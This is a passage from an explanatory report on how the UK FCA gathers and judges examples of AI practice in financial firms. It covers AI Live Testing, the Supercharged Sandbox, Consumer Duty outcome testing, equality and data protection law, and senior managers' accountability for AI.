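This kind of contact reaches small firms and technology suppliers that supervisors seldom visit, but it mostly produces firms' descriptions of their own work. A lender may report that staff review every loan application the model rejects, when in practice they approve the model's decision after a few seconds. Because the FCA promised to anonymise the examples, outsiders cannot ask the lender or its customers what happens. The FCA knows who the firms are and can check their descriptions, but readers have to trust that it did.

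The FCA also wanted to know what respondents considered "good" practice, according to A&O Shearman's *UK FCA re-opens AI input zone to gather views on AI practices* (2026). The industry therefore had a chance to influence the standard as well as supply the examples. Firms often know better than a regulator what is practical, but they may also favour a practice because it is cheap. For example, a notice telling customers that they are talking to a chatbot costs far less than finding out whether customers with poor literacy understand the chatbot's answers.

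### Supervisory work

Supervisors can demand documents and compare firms. They also see firms that would never volunteer, which makes supervision the most likely source of examples of poor practice. Supervisors spend more of their time on large firms and on firms where they suspect a problem, so their evidence has a different bias from evidence that firms volunteer.

Regulators' examples of AI use can come from reviews of other subjects. Linklaters notes that the FCA, in its report on how firms treat vulnerable customers, highlighted as good practice an AI tool that checked call recordings for signs of vulnerability.

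Other reviews are about AI itself. The FCA's September review of advanced AI and cyber resilience, for example, covered how firms use, test and prepare for such models, according to A&O Shearman's *UK FCA findings on frontier AI and cyber resilience* (2026). The review found that firms still regard human oversight as critical even as they automate more of this work, according to Regulation Tomorrow's summary. This is the firms' opinion, and the FCA did not compare firms with and without human oversight.

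### The figure of 200 firms

Read literally, Law360's figure of more than 200 is the number of firms with failings, not the number of firms the FCA consulted or reviewed.

The literal reading, that the FCA found failings at more than 200 firms, is doubtful. The FCA's own description of the publication gives no number. Finding failings at that many firms would probably have meant examining many more, since some firms must have supplied the good practice. That would probably be a larger exercise than the FCA's sanctions review in May, which covered more than 150 firms in total. The FCA may instead have drawn on its contact with more than 200 firms and found failings at some of them.

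By May 2026, the FCA had already published a similar number on its *AI* web page, where it said that its AI testing and machine learning services had helped over 200 firms. This number counts firms that received help, and nothing connects it to the number in Law360. It must also include services other than AI Live Testing and the Supercharged Sandbox, which had filled only 38 places between them by then. The claim that 200 firms had failings is therefore unconfirmed, and it would be a mistake to use it to measure how badly the industry manages AI.

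### Why the FCA set up AI Live Testing

The FCA proposed AI Live Testing in April 2025 and summarised the 67 responses that September in *FS25/5* (2025). Only 15 came from firms the FCA regulates. The rest came from consultancies, AI companies, universities, trade associations and others. The respondents included Advai, the testing company that now supports the programme, and NatWest and Palindrome, which both later took part.

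Respondents used the term "proof of concept paralysis" for projects that stall because of unclear rules or a lack of skills. Part of the difficulty is deciding when a system is good enough. Respondents asked whether a model must be right 90% or 95% of the time, and whether it must match a human or do considerably better. They also pointed out that AI systems can give different answers to the same question, and that a model's performance can become erratic as the data it receives drift away from its training data.

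Some respondents asked for case studies from the tests, and one wrote that "firms are often more convinced by peer examples than theoretical advice". Respondents to the 2022 discussion paper had also asked for case studies.

### Who can take part in AI Live Testing

The FCA's *AI Live Testing Revised Terms of Reference*, which it issued in January 2026 for the second group of firms, required applicants to show that:

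- they provide financial products or services, or supply AI models that matter to financial markets;
- they actively use AI in the project they want to test;
- the project is important to financial services, which may rule out tools for areas such as marketing, IT or human resources;
- they have a well-developed prototype and have started to think about testing it;
- the project is likely to advance at least one of the FCA's objectives and could contribute to UK economic growth.

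The prototype also had to be nearly ready for use, with plans to launch within months. Applicants had to have identified the risks specific to their AI and done some testing, and they had to show that principles of AI governance had influenced the design. An FCA panel then chose among the eligible applicants, looking for a mix of large and small firms and for innovative projects likely to benefit consumers or markets.

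These conditions make sense for a programme that exposes real customers to new systems, but they mean that the FCA admitted only firms that were already doing much of what it would call good practice. A firm that had never considered the risks of its chatbot could not join, so the programme provides little evidence of how such firms behave.

### What happens in a test

The FCA tests whole AI systems, not only the models inside them. Towers (2026) explains in *AI Live Testing* that the risks of AI depend on how a firm uses it, so the system includes the setting in which the firm uses the model, human oversight, evaluation methods, and controls on inputs and outputs. The same language model might be safe in a tool that drafts letters for staff to check, but harmful in one that sends the letters itself.

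The work has three phases. Suppose a lender wants to offer a chatbot to customers who have fallen behind on their loans.

1. **Discovery.** The lender, the FCA and Advai discuss what the chatbot is for, how it works, who oversees it and what could go wrong. They might decide that the main risks are that it agrees to repayments a customer cannot afford, or misses signs that a customer is in distress.
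2. **Framework validation.** The FCA and Advai assess whether the lender's planned tests, safeguards and monitoring address those risks. If the lender planned to measure only how quickly the chatbot closes conversations, this is where they should notice.
3. **Testing and evaluation.** The lender runs the chatbot with real customers and monitors it against the agreed risks and measures. The FCA may ask for the monitoring data, and the lender and the FCA evaluate the results together.

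Each group's tests last about six months, although the time depends on how long it takes to collect enough data.

### What the FCA offers, and what it does not waive

Participants get help from Advai's technical staff and from FCA specialists in the relevant rules. The FCA's terms also allow it to give a firm individual guidance, or to waive or modify a requirement, where appropriate, but joining does not guarantee any of these. Under the Financial Services and Markets Act 2000, the FCA can waive a rule only if complying would be unduly burdensome or would not achieve the rule's purpose, and only if the waiver would not harm the FCA's objectives. It cannot waive equality or data protection law.

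The FCA expects participants to hold any authorisation they need before they start, and to have a plan for dealing with harm to customers. It can end a firm's participation at any time. It does not audit or certify participants' systems, so a firm that completes the programme cannot advertise its chatbot as approved by the FCA.

A few respondents to *FS25/5* asked for a "safe harbour" that would give firms some regulatory comfort in return for sharing their findings, including failures. Respondents also wanted the programme kept separate from supervision. The terms provide for confidentiality but include neither of these protections. Participants therefore have some reason to be careful about what they tell the FCA, even though the programme depends on them being open about what went wrong.

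### The firms and their uses of AI

The first group started work with the FCA in October 2025. The FCA named seven participants: Gain Credit, Homeprotect, NatWest, Monzo, Santander, Scottish Widows and Snorkl. Many of their projects were for retail customers, such as AI to help people resolve debts, to give financial advice, to handle complaints and to support decisions about spending and saving.

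The second group began testing in April 2026. The FCA (2026) chose eight firms: Aereve, Barclays, Coadjute, Experian, GoCardless, Lloyds Banking Group (through Scottish Widows), Palindrome and UBS. It listed these uses without matching them to firms:

- "targeted support" for investments, meaning suggestions designed for groups of customers in similar situations;
- explanations of consumers' credit scores;
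- payments by AI agents;
- detection of money laundering;
- checks on customers' identities.

The technology also varied. The second group is testing AI agents, small language models and neurosymbolic AI, which combines models that learn from data with explicit logical rules. A neurosymbolic system might use a language model to read a customer's documents, then apply fixed rules to decide whether the customer qualifies.

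The programme has involved 14 of the tens of thousands of firms that the FCA regulates, counting Scottish Widows once because it appears in both groups. Many are well-known banks. A small mortgage broker that buys a chatbot from a supplier has no compliance department like Barclays', so it may not be able to copy what Barclays does.

### The evaluation report has not appeared

The FCA promised to publish an evaluation of AI Live Testing but has postponed it several times. It originally planned to publish in spring 2026, according to Linklaters. In September 2025, the FCA (2025) committed to reporting at the end of a process of about 12 months. In its January 2026 terms, it moved the date to late 2026 because the testing phase can take months. It now expects to publish in the first quarter of 2027.

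There are no findings yet on whether the programme works. The delay is understandable, because a report in spring 2026 would have come out just as the second group started. But when the FCA published its October examples, it had not yet published any evaluation of the first group, and the second was still testing. The examples may include lessons from those firms, but the data behind them are not public.

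### The Supercharged Sandbox

The Supercharged Sandbox is for firms at an earlier stage that are still finding out whether an idea works. The FCA set it up with the chipmaker NVIDIA, which provides computing power and AI software. It runs on the FCA's existing Digital Sandbox, which uses infrastructure from the technology company NayaOne. Participants also get technical support and synthetic data (artificial records that imitate the patterns in real ones), so a start-up can test a fraud detector without access to real people's bank accounts.

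The FCA chose 23 firms from 132 applications for the first group, according to NayaOne's *Inside the FCA’s Supercharged Sandbox Showcase* (2026). The firms began in October 2025, and 20 of them presented their systems at an event in London on 28 and 29 January 2026. One participant, Napier AI, planned to build models that detect money laundering from frequency patterns in synthetic data. FinTech Global's *Napier AI joins FCA Supercharged Sandbox* (2025) reports that the company hoped to find complex laundering networks in real time and outperform existing systems, which rely on fixed rules.

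Applications for the second group rose by 51%, which suggests about 200 applications for the 21 places reported by Retail Banker International. Scottish Widows also got one of these places, as did the payments company TrueLayer and the debt charity Money Advice Trust. The projects include work on vulnerable and underserved customers and on more efficient compliance. The AI company Anthropic is also supporting this round.

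According to the FCA's *Supercharged Sandbox* page, the second group started on 13 July 2026 and was due to present its work on 25 and 26 November, after the October publication. The FCA could therefore have used only the group's first three months of work in the examples. As with AI Live Testing, taking part does not mean the FCA approves of a product.

The two programmes produce different kinds of evidence:

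| | Supercharged Sandbox | AI Live Testing |
|---|---|---|
| Stage of development | Early experiments | Launch, or shortly before it |
| Data | Synthetic | Real |
| Real customers involved | No | Yes |
| Main support | Computing power, software, data and technical help | Advice on testing, risks and the FCA's rules |
| First group | 23 firms | 7 firms |
| Second group | 21 organisations | 8 firms |
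| What it can reveal | Whether an idea is technically workable | How a system performs in use |

Success in the Sandbox is weak evidence that a system will be safe. A model may find every case of money laundering that the designers put into a synthetic dataset and still miss real criminals, who change their methods to avoid detection. Synthetic customers do not misunderstand a chatbot's answer or hide their money problems out of embarrassment. The Sandbox provides better evidence about the practices of careful developers, such as how they record their tests and decide to abandon a design.

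### How typical are the examples?

Both AI Lab programmes rely on volunteers, and a firm that invites its regulator to examine its AI is probably better run than most. The good practice in the October publication may therefore be less common than a reader would assume. The poor practice could be more common, because badly run firms have good reason not to volunteer. The examples do not show how common either is, since each could come from a single firm.

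In 2026, the Bank of England and the FCA conducted their fourth survey of AI in the industry, *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services*. Burges Salmon (2026), a law firm, explains that firms had until 31 July to respond and that the questions covered how they develop, deploy and use AI, including generative AI and AI agents. Earlier rounds took place in 2019, 2022 and 2024, so the series can show how adoption has changed. But the survey was voluntary, and firms with little interest in AI may not have responded.

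In the 2024 round of the survey, 75% of firms were already using AI, up from 58% in 2022, according to the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024). Foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind most chatbots, accounted for 17% of uses. Just over half of uses involved some automated decision-making, but only 2% were fully autonomous. Almost half of the firms said they only partly understood the AI they used, while about a third said they understood it completely.

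The last of these results is the most useful for judging the October examples. If many firms only partly understand their own systems, a firm that can explain its lending model in detail is unusual, however routine an example makes this look. But the 2024 figures predate the recent growth in AI agents, so they probably understate how much firms now let AI do without a person's approval.

The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's more recent *2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* found that 81% of the financial firms surveyed were adopting AI. According to Burges Salmon, the full sample of 628 organisations included 203 financial technology companies and 149 established financial firms, and the rest were AI suppliers, central banks and regulators. The 81% is not directly comparable with the UK's 75%, because the mix of firms is different and "adopting" may include firms that have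 only begun to experiment.

On 19 November 2026, a month after the October publication, the FCA (2026) launched a platform of real-world examples of AI adoption across financial services to help firms spot trends and opportunities. A large enough collection might show which uses of AI are spreading, though firms are more likely to publicise a successful project than one they abandoned. Adoption is also not evidence of quality, since twenty insurers could all use AI to assess claims and all do it badly.

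### Do the practices reduce harm?

It is hard to show that a practice protects customers. Suppose a lender starts comparing its refusal rates across customer groups, and complaints fall the following year. The comparison may have helped, but complaints could also have fallen because interest rates dropped or fewer people applied. To find out, the lender would need something to compare itself with, such as similar lenders that had not made the change.

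AI Live Testing comes closest to providing such evidence, because a firm has to identify the risks and choose its measures before the test starts, which makes it harder to pick out flattering results afterwards. But six months is too short to see some kinds of harm. A borrower may take years to default on a loan that was never affordable, and a pension customer may not discover the cost of bad advice until retirement. The firm and the FCA also evaluate the results jointly, and both would like the programme to succeed.

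Respondents to *FS25/5* suggested ways to get better evidence. They proposed that the FCA publish anonymised benchmarks, so that a firm could compare its model's performance with the range for similar uses, and that firms send performance data to a repository of AI incidents that the FCA would monitor. Some also wanted firms to focus less on the model and more on its results, such as who gets accepted or refused. With such data from many firms, the FCA could begin to check whether firms that follow its examples cause less harm.

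Some practices need less evidence than others. A firm that never checks how its chatbot treats vulnerable customers cannot know whether it is harming them, which is enough to call this an area for improvement without statistics. Evidence matters more when a practice is expensive or has a plausible alternative. For example, having staff review every refused loan might catch the model's mistakes, or it might add delays and new mistakes.

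## What counts as good and poor practice when AI affects customers?

The Consumer Duty concerns results for customers, so a firm needs evidence of how its AI system affects them. Good average results aren't enough, because the system can still fail a small group of customers. According to EconoTimes, the customer examples in the October publication cover how firms test results across customer groups.

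Cormac Bradley of Broadstone told Actuarial Post that the publication highlights the importance of suitable controls where AI affects a firm's obligations under the Duty, particularly when it informs decisions with significant financial consequences for customers. Those would include refusing a loan or rejecting an insurance claim, but usually not sorting incoming emails. Both accounts describe the customer examples by theme, without giving details of individual firms or the FCA's reasons for approving or objecting.

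### Customer examples from related FCA reviews

The FCA's reviews of other subjects also include customer examples, some of which involve AI. These examples are not part of the October publication, but they concern the same Duty.

One example comes from the FCA's July 2026 findings on how firms monitor outcomes. A firm had used customer feedback and operational data to improve the chat service in its app. According to Stevens (2026), in *What connects broccoli, AI and good practice*, it added AI that recognises keywords in customers' messages. The FCA presented this as good practice because the firm could spot possible signs of vulnerability, send customers to the right team sooner and respond much faster. The example relates mainly to the Consumer Duty's consumer support outcome.

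Stevens, of the charity Money and Mental Health, points out that this was probably not generative AI. Contact centres have used keyword recognition and automated routing for well over a decade. Keywords are also a crude signal. The system may flag a customer who writes "I'm struggling to log in" but miss one who writes "my husband always dealt with the bills".

In a weaker case from the July findings, a firm had changed its LiveChat service, but advisers still passed customers to one another and did not always resolve complex issues the first time. The firm had acted on a known problem without making sure that the change worked. Stevens' account does not suggest that the change involved AI, but a firm that adds a chatbot could easily make the same mistake if it measures only how long customers wait for a first reply.

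The FCA's 2025 review of how firms treat vulnerable customers highlighted an earlier example, an AI tool that checked call recordings for signs of vulnerability. Deloitte's *Vulnerable customers what lies ahead* suggests that the FCA is particularly interested in firms using AI to identify these customers more systematically. Because such a tool checks recordings, it can improve a customer's next conversation with the firm but not the one it has just analysed.

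### Defining a good outcome before launch

A firm can't tell whether a system works until it has decided what a good result is. Insurance Age's *FCA finds ineffective monitoring of outcomes for vulnerable customers* reports that some firms in the 2025 review were unclear about what a good outcome was for these customers and had no clear measures.

Take a bank that wants an AI system to decide whether borrowers in difficulty get a payment break, meaning a few months in which they pay nothing. The bank could define a good outcome in four steps:

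1. List the customers who will use the system and what they need. Some will have lost a job, and some will be too ill to write a clear request.
2. Describe the right result from the customer's point of view. Borrowers who cannot pay should get a break. Those who can pay should usually not, because interest builds up during the break and leaves them owing more.
3. Choose measures, such as how often the system reaches the decision that a trained member of staff would reach with all the facts, and how many customers are in arrears six months later.
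4. Set the point at which the bank will step in. For example, it might send a group's cases to staff if the system's accuracy for that group falls below 90%.

In the third step, the bank can compare the system's decisions with those of staff within days, but staff make mistakes and have biases of their own. Arrears, the other measure, show more about customers' lives, but the figures arrive late and depend on many things besides the bank's decision.

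The Duty sets no minimum level of accuracy, so the bank has to choose its own threshold. A reasonable threshold depends on how much harm a mistake would cause. A chatbot that gives the wrong opening hours wastes a customer's morning, while a system that wrongly refuses a payment break may leave someone unable to pay the rent.

Bird & Bird note that in 2024 the FCA linked fairness in AI to its guidance on vulnerable customers. In that guidance, the FCA expects firms to consider these customers at every stage of designing a product or service.

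### Testing with real customers

The bank would normally start by running old requests for payment breaks through the system and comparing its decisions with those of experienced staff. This takes few resources and harms nobody, but it leaves out people who never managed to make a request, such as those who gave up on the form.

Next, the bank asks people to try the service, including some with poor literacy, mental health problems or little confidence online. They may misread a question or leave out the most important fact. According to Financial Institutions News, the FCA has described regular testing of communications with vulnerable groups as good practice.

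The bank can then run the system on live requests while staff continue to make the decisions. This shows how well the system handles current customers' requests without exposing customers to its mistakes. If the results are good enough, the bank lets the system decide a small share of cases, has staff check its decisions, and gradually expands its use.

Few firms seem to test this thoroughly. The FCA surveyed 725 firms and 1,500 consumers, among other work, for *Delivering good outcomes for customers in vulnerable circumstances*, the full report of its 2025 review. According to Deloitte's summary, only 29% of firms had tested how their products or services affected vulnerable customers, and only 54% trained staff outside customer-facing roles, such as product designers, on vulnerability. The firms answered multiple-choice questions about themselves, so the true figures may be lower. At a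 webinar in March 2025, the FCA also called for more consumer testing, according to Simmons & Simmons' *FCA review*.

Tests should cover personalised services as well as decisions. PwC's *Scaling customer facing AI unlocking better outcomes and Consumer Duty compliance* advises firms to assess whether personalisation could unintentionally exclude or disadvantage some groups. For example, an app that recommends savings accounts based on customers' clicks may have little data on people who rarely use it, and so show them worse accounts.

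### Comparing results between groups

To illustrate with invented figures, suppose the bank's system decides 10,000 requests for payment breaks, 1,000 of them from vulnerable customers. Staff later check whether each decision was correct.

| Group | Cases | Correct | Wrong | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vulnerable customers | 1,000 | 700 | 300 | 70% |
| Other customers | 9,000 | 8,820 | 180 | 98% |
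| All customers | 10,000 | 9,520 | 480 | 95.2% |

The system gets 30% of vulnerable customers' cases wrong, compared with 2% for other customers, even though vulnerable customers are the most likely to be hurt by a mistake. They make up a tenth of the cases but account for almost two-thirds of the errors. A manager who sees only the bottom row would probably still be satisfied with the system.

The average hides the problem because it weights each group by its size. With 98% accuracy for the other 90% of customers and 70% for the vulnerable 10%, overall accuracy is 95.2%. If accuracy for vulnerable customers fell from 80% to 70% in a month, the average would fall by only one percentage point. The average can even rise while the harm gets worse. If an update raised accuracy for other customers to 99.5% but cut it to 60% for vulnerable customers, overall accuracy would rise to almost 95.6%,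 while 100 more vulnerable customers would get the wrong decision.

Separate monitoring would reveal the gap at once, and a threshold of 90% for each group would require the bank to step in. It could send vulnerable customers' requests to staff while it looks for the cause. Reviewers would read the 300 wrong decisions and note whether the system had refused breaks that people needed or granted breaks that cost them money. They might find that most of these customers had written long, indirect messages and that the system had missed the important part. The bank would then correct the system, retest it on similar messages and contact the customers it had wrongly refused.

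Financial Institutions News reports that some firms already list outcomes for vulnerable customers separately in their management reports, which helps them see trends sooner and limit harm. But the FCA looked closely at outcomes monitoring in 29 firms for its 2025 review, and Insurance Age reports that most of them could not show that they monitored vulnerable customers' outcomes effectively and acted on the results. Twenty-nine firms are too few to represent the whole industry, but the finding suggests that many firms would have seen only the bottom row of the table.

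A bank would review a sample, because checking every decision takes too much staff time. A random sample of 200 cases would include only about 20 vulnerable customers. If the true accuracy for this group were 70%, the measured figure could easily fall anywhere from 50% to 90%. Reviewing 300 vulnerable customers' cases would narrow that range to roughly 65% to 75%. The group that most needs checking is often the smallest, so the bank has to review more of its cases than a random sample would include.

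Demographic parity would be a less useful measure here. Vulnerable customers are more likely to need a payment break, so equal approval rates could be a sign that the system is overlooking their circumstances.

### When a firm does not know who is vulnerable

The table depends on the bank knowing which customers are vulnerable, which it often doesn't. Asthana and Lovegrove, in *Vulnerable customers*, an article for the accountancy firm Grant Thornton, report an FCA finding that 58% of vulnerable customers do not tell financial firms about their circumstances. The article also gives 58% for a separate finding about customers who did disclose, so one of the figures may be wrong. Even if the true share is somewhat lower, a firm's records will leave out many of the people it wants to check on.

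Missing records can make a system look fairer than it is. Suppose that only 420 of the bank's 1,000 vulnerable customers have told it about their circumstances. Staff double-check the cases of these 420, so the bank gets 90% of them right, compared with about 56% for the other 580. Accuracy for all vulnerable customers is still 70%, but the bank's report compares 90% for customers with a vulnerability on file with about 95% for everyone without one on file. The report therefore shows a gap of about five percentage points, although the gap between vulnerable customers and other customers is 28 points.

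One remedy is to make it easier and more worthwhile for customers to disclose their needs. Financial Institutions News lists "tell-us-once" systems among the FCA's examples of good practice. With these systems, a customer explains a need once, and the firm makes the same adjustment in later contacts. According to Simmons & Simmons, the FCA said at its March 2025 webinar that customers needed more encouragement to disclose their needs.

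Data on protected characteristics, the personal attributes that discrimination law covers, can be even harder to obtain. A bank knows its customers' ages but has little reason to record their religion or sexual orientation, and many people would object if it asked about these on a loan application.

Leaving such information out of a model does not make the model fair, because other data can act as a proxy, or stand-in, for it. Postcodes can partly reveal ethnicity, and shopping habits can reveal a pregnancy or an illness. A model may use these patterns without anyone intending it to, and a bank that holds no data on ethnicity cannot easily check whether this is happening.

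Firms can also use proxies to look for unfair treatment, for instance by estimating customers' ethnicity from their surnames and neighbourhoods. This may reveal a large gap, but the estimates are wrong for many individuals, and the errors tend to make differences between groups look smaller than they are. The estimates can also be intrusive. A bank that uses pharmacy spending to guess which customers are ill could then offer them help, or sell them expensive credit.

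Some tests avoid these problems. For example, the bank could invite a sample of customers to volunteer information about themselves, and keep it from the people and systems that make decisions. The customers who reply may not be typical, but the bank at least gets the information directly from them.

It could also write pairs of test requests that differ in one detail, such as a mention of depression, and check whether the system treats them differently. This needs no customer data. But real customers with depression may also have irregular incomes, gaps in employment or a different way of writing, so a system can pass the paired test and still treat them badly.

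### Explaining a decision to the customer

The October publication has no separate heading for explanations, but the Duty's consumer understanding outcome still applies to them. If the bank refuses a customer a payment break, the customer needs to know why and what to do next.

Before the system makes a decision, the bank has to arrange to record which data it uses, which version of the model runs and what it produces, because these may be impossible to reconstruct later. After the decision, the bank identifies the factors that made the most difference. With a simple scoring formula, staff can read these off directly. With a more complex model, they might change one input at a time and see when the decision changes. If the system would have granted the break with the customer's monthly income £200 lower, income was an important factor.

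The bank then has to explain the reason in plain words. "Your application did not meet our criteria" is accurate but useless. A better letter would say that the bank refused the payment break because its records show enough income to cover the payments, and would invite the customer to send new evidence if that income has fallen. This lets the customer spot a mistake. Someone who lost their job last week, for example, would see that the bank's information is out of date.

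A language model can draft such letters, but it may give a convincing reason that had nothing to do with the decision. So the bank should take the reasons from its record of the decision and check that the letter matches them.

The last step is to test whether customers understand the letter, for example by asking a few of them to explain in their own words why the bank refused and what they could do. The FCA published a review of consumer understanding on 13 March 2026, after surveying 38 firms. According to Forvis Mazars' *FCA consumer understanding*, the regulator also considered a national survey that found many people had low confidence in everyday numeracy. A letter full of percentages and model scores would not help these people. Financial Institutions News also lists overly long documents with few signposts among the FCA's areas for improvement.

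### Handing a customer to a member of staff

Some customer conversations should be passed from AI to a person. Linklaters' *FCA shares AI themes and launches AI test service* warns that automation could harm vulnerable customers if it removes human contact or introduces bias.

Stevens describes a successful handover from a bank's chatbot to its staff. Money and Mental Health had a mystery shopper, a tester posing as a customer, use the bank's in-app chat. The shopper disclosed a mental health problem and said it was affecting their spending. Within about a minute, the chatbot detected this and passed the conversation to a member of staff, who asked open questions and suggested a specialist team. The shopper was not comfortable using the telephone, so the adviser brought the specialists into the chat instead. The shopper never had to repeat their story. The specialist first dealt with the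 immediate risk of financial harm, then discussed ways to manage spending and where to find mental health support.

This was a single conversation with a bank that the charity had worked with for years, so it is not evidence of how chatbots usually perform. But it does show what a firm has to arrange in advance:

- signals that trigger a transfer, including a simple request to speak to a person;
- a record of the conversation that reaches the adviser before the adviser replies;
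- staff who have the training and authority to change the outcome;
- a choice of channels, for people who cannot use the telephone or cannot type.

The trigger for transferring customers to staff is difficult to set. Transferring too many makes those who need help wait behind people who only wanted to reset a password, while transferring too few can leave someone in distress with a chatbot for twenty minutes. A firm can check for both problems by reviewing samples of transferred conversations and of those that stayed with the chatbot.

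### What the Equality Act 2010 adds

In Great Britain, the Equality Act 2010 prohibits discrimination by anyone who provides a service to the public, including banks and insurers. For services, the protected characteristics are age (for adults), disability, gender reassignment, pregnancy and maternity, race, religion or belief, sex, and sexual orientation. These characteristics overlap only partly with the FCA's definition of vulnerability and with the "special category" data that receives extra protection under data protection law.

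| Customer | Vulnerable? | Relevant protected characteristic | Special category data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Has had severe depression for two years | Probably | Disability | Yes, health |
| Lost a job last month | Probably | None | No |
| Is 80, healthy and confident with money | Not necessarily | Age | No |
| Belongs to an ethnic minority and has no financial difficulties | Not necessarily | Race | Yes, ethnic origin |

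A bank that compares only vulnerable customers with everyone else could therefore miss discrimination against the last two.

Direct discrimination means treating someone less favourably because of a protected characteristic. Indirect discrimination means applying the same criterion to everyone when it puts one group at a particular disadvantage, unless the firm can show that the criterion is a proportionate way to achieve a legitimate aim. A lending model that uses postcodes might discriminate indirectly by race. The lender could plausibly argue that predicting repayment is a legitimate aim, but it would struggle to show that using postcodes was proportionate if the model predicted repayment just as well without them.

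Customers can bring such a claim without understanding the model. *Essop v Home Office* (2017) concerned a promotion test that older and ethnic minority candidates failed more often. The UK Supreme Court ruled that the claimants did not have to prove why the test disadvantaged their group. By the same reasoning, a lender could not defend an unexplained gap in approval rates merely by saying that nobody knows how the model works. The customer would still need evidence of the gap, which usually only the lender has.

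The Act also requires firms, as service providers, to anticipate disabled customers' needs and make reasonable adjustments for them. A bank that offers support only through a chatbot, or tells a customer to call when they cannot use the telephone, may breach this duty even if its AI makes accurate decisions.

Financial services firms have an exception that lets them take age into account, provided that any risk assessment based on it uses relevant information from a source they can reasonably rely on. Insurers have a similar exception for disability. They may not use sex to set individual premiums, so an insurer has a legal problem as well as a statistical one if its pricing model learns a close proxy for sex.

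Unlike the Consumer Duty, the Act lets customers sue. A lender with a biased model may therefore face both a customer's lawsuit and questions from the FCA about the same decisions.

### What data protection law adds

Data protection law applies whenever a firm uses information about identifiable people. It has special rules for significant decisions that a firm makes without meaningful human involvement. A decision is significant if it has a legal effect on someone or affects them in a similarly serious way, as an automatic refusal of credit would.

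Until 2026, Article 22 of the UK General Data Protection Regulation (UK GDPR) allowed solely automated decisions with legal or similarly significant effects on a person only if they were necessary for a contract with that person, authorised by law or based on the person's explicit consent. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced it with Articles 22A to 22D. GLACIS (2026), a vendor's guide for financial firms, dates the change to 5 February 2026. Older briefings, such as Kennedys' *Deploying AI in financial services in the UK*, describe the new articles as not yet in force.

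For most data, the new law now lets a firm make significant automated decisions on other lawful grounds, including its legitimate interests, as long as it provides safeguards. The firm must tell the person about the decision and let them comment on it, contest it and get a human to intervene. This weakens the objection, made by a respondent to the 2022 discussion paper, that data protection law effectively bans automated decisions.

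Tight limits remain for special category data, which include health, ethnic origin, religion and sexual orientation. A firm generally needs explicit consent to use such data in a significant automated decision. Otherwise, the decision must be necessary for a contract or authorised by law, and the firm must also have a substantial public interest ground for using the data. For the bank with the payment breaks, a customer's depression may be the best reason to grant a break, but the stricter rules apply if the system takes it into account. The bank could ask for consent or have a member of staff make the decision.

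The staff member must have real influence on the result. If someone approves each refusal after a few seconds, without the time or authority to disagree, the decision is likely to count as automated in law.

The Data Protection Act 2018 allows firms to use special category data, such as ethnicity, religion, health and sexual orientation, to monitor whether groups are treated equally. They may not use the data for this purpose in decisions about a particular person, or in ways likely to cause substantial damage or distress. Privacy law therefore does not usually prevent a bank from testing its model for bias by ethnicity, though the bank still has to obtain the data and keep them secure.

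Firms must also carry out a data protection impact assessment before using AI in a way likely to create a high risk to people's rights. Kennedys add that firms should be able to give meaningful explanations of decisions, in line with guidance from the Information Commissioner's Office and the Alan Turing Institute. A firm's privacy notice should match what the firm can show its system does. For example, a bank cannot promise that its staff review every decision if they review one in fifty.

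According to GLACIS, people have also had a right since 19 June 2026 to complain about how their data is used. They complain first to the firm, which must acknowledge the complaint within 30 days. These complaints give the bank more evidence about its system, particularly if it records which ones came from customers whose vulnerability it had missed.

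## Who in a firm is accountable for its AI systems?

Senior managers are accountable for a firm's AI, although the Senior Managers and Certification Regime (SMCR) has no role solely for AI. Different managers are often responsible for choosing, running and checking a system, so the firm has to decide in advance who is accountable for each part. The October publication covers how firms assign this responsibility.

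In *Data Quality for AI Governance*, the publicist Wraight (2026) bluntly summarises the FCA's findings on governance in the heading of a media alert: "FCA paper finds weak oversight, unclear accountability and monitoring gaps". All three problems are plausible, but the heading is not in the FCA's words and gives no examples.

### How the SMCR assigns responsibility

A firm must update a senior manager's statement of responsibilities when the job changes significantly. Banks, most insurers and the larger firms that the FCA classes as "enhanced" must also make a senior manager responsible for each business area and activity, and keep a map of how these responsibilities fit together. If one of these firms uses an AI system for lending, the system therefore falls within a senior manager's area, even if nobody's statement mentions AI.

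| Senior manager | Firms that usually have one | What the role may cover |
|---|---|---|
| Chief executive | Most firms | The whole business, including how other managers divide the work |
| Head of a business area | Banks, insurers and enhanced firms | The decisions that AI makes about the area's customers |
| Chief risk officer | Banks, insurers and enhanced firms | Standards for testing and approval, and independent checks |
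| Chief operations officer, often the head of technology | Banks, insurers and enhanced firms | Installing and running the system, and often managing its supplier |
| Head of compliance | Most firms | Advice and checks on whether the use of AI meets FCA rules |
| Executive director | Most companies | In a small firm, often all of the above |

The FCA has consulted on adding AI to existing senior managers' statements, as well as on a new responsibility for AI and guidance on reasonable steps, according to Foot Anstey's *What FCA wants to see from advisers using AI*. Firms can add AI to these statements without waiting for the FCA. For example, a bank can write in its head of lending's statement that the job includes responsibility for decisions made by the bank's credit models.

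The guide *AI governance for financial services firms* suggests that firms consider putting one person in charge of AI if their use of AI is mature enough and a candidate has the right skills. It also recommends that the executives whose business areas use the models remain accountable for the models' decisions. The two suggestions are compatible if, for example, the head of AI sets common standards and the head of lending is accountable for who gets a loan. A head of AI who is accountable for every model also needs the authority to make the lending department stop using one.

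In the 2024 survey by the Bank of England and the FCA, 84% of firms using AI said that someone was accountable for their overall approach to it. For individual uses, most firms named three or more accountable people or bodies. Sharing accountability can be sensible when each has a distinct task, but it can also lead each to assume that another is checking the model.

### The duty of responsibility and "reasonable steps"

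Senior managers are not automatically liable when their firm breaks a rule. Under what the FCA calls the duty of responsibility, it has to prove that:

- the firm broke a rule;
- the manager was responsible at the time for the activity in which this happened;
- the manager did not take the steps that a person in that position could reasonably be expected to take to prevent the breach or stop it.

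Parliament originally made managers prove that they had acted reasonably, but moved the burden to the regulators in 2016.

The FCA judges whether a manager took reasonable steps by what a competent manager in the same job would have done at the time. It considers what the manager knew or should have known, whether they chose suitable people to do the work, and how they responded to warnings. Managers may delegate tasks, but they must supervise the people who carry them out. Separate conduct rules require managers to take reasonable steps to control their part of the business effectively, and the FCA can also act on a breach of these rules.

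The Treasury Committee had asked how much senior managers should know about their AI. The legal test does not set a fixed level of knowledge. A head of lending probably doesn't need to understand the mathematics of a credit model, but would struggle to defend not knowing what kinds of applicants the model refuses, or who would notice if it went wrong. The chief risk officer may need more technical knowledge, or staff who have it, to judge whether the testing was adequate.

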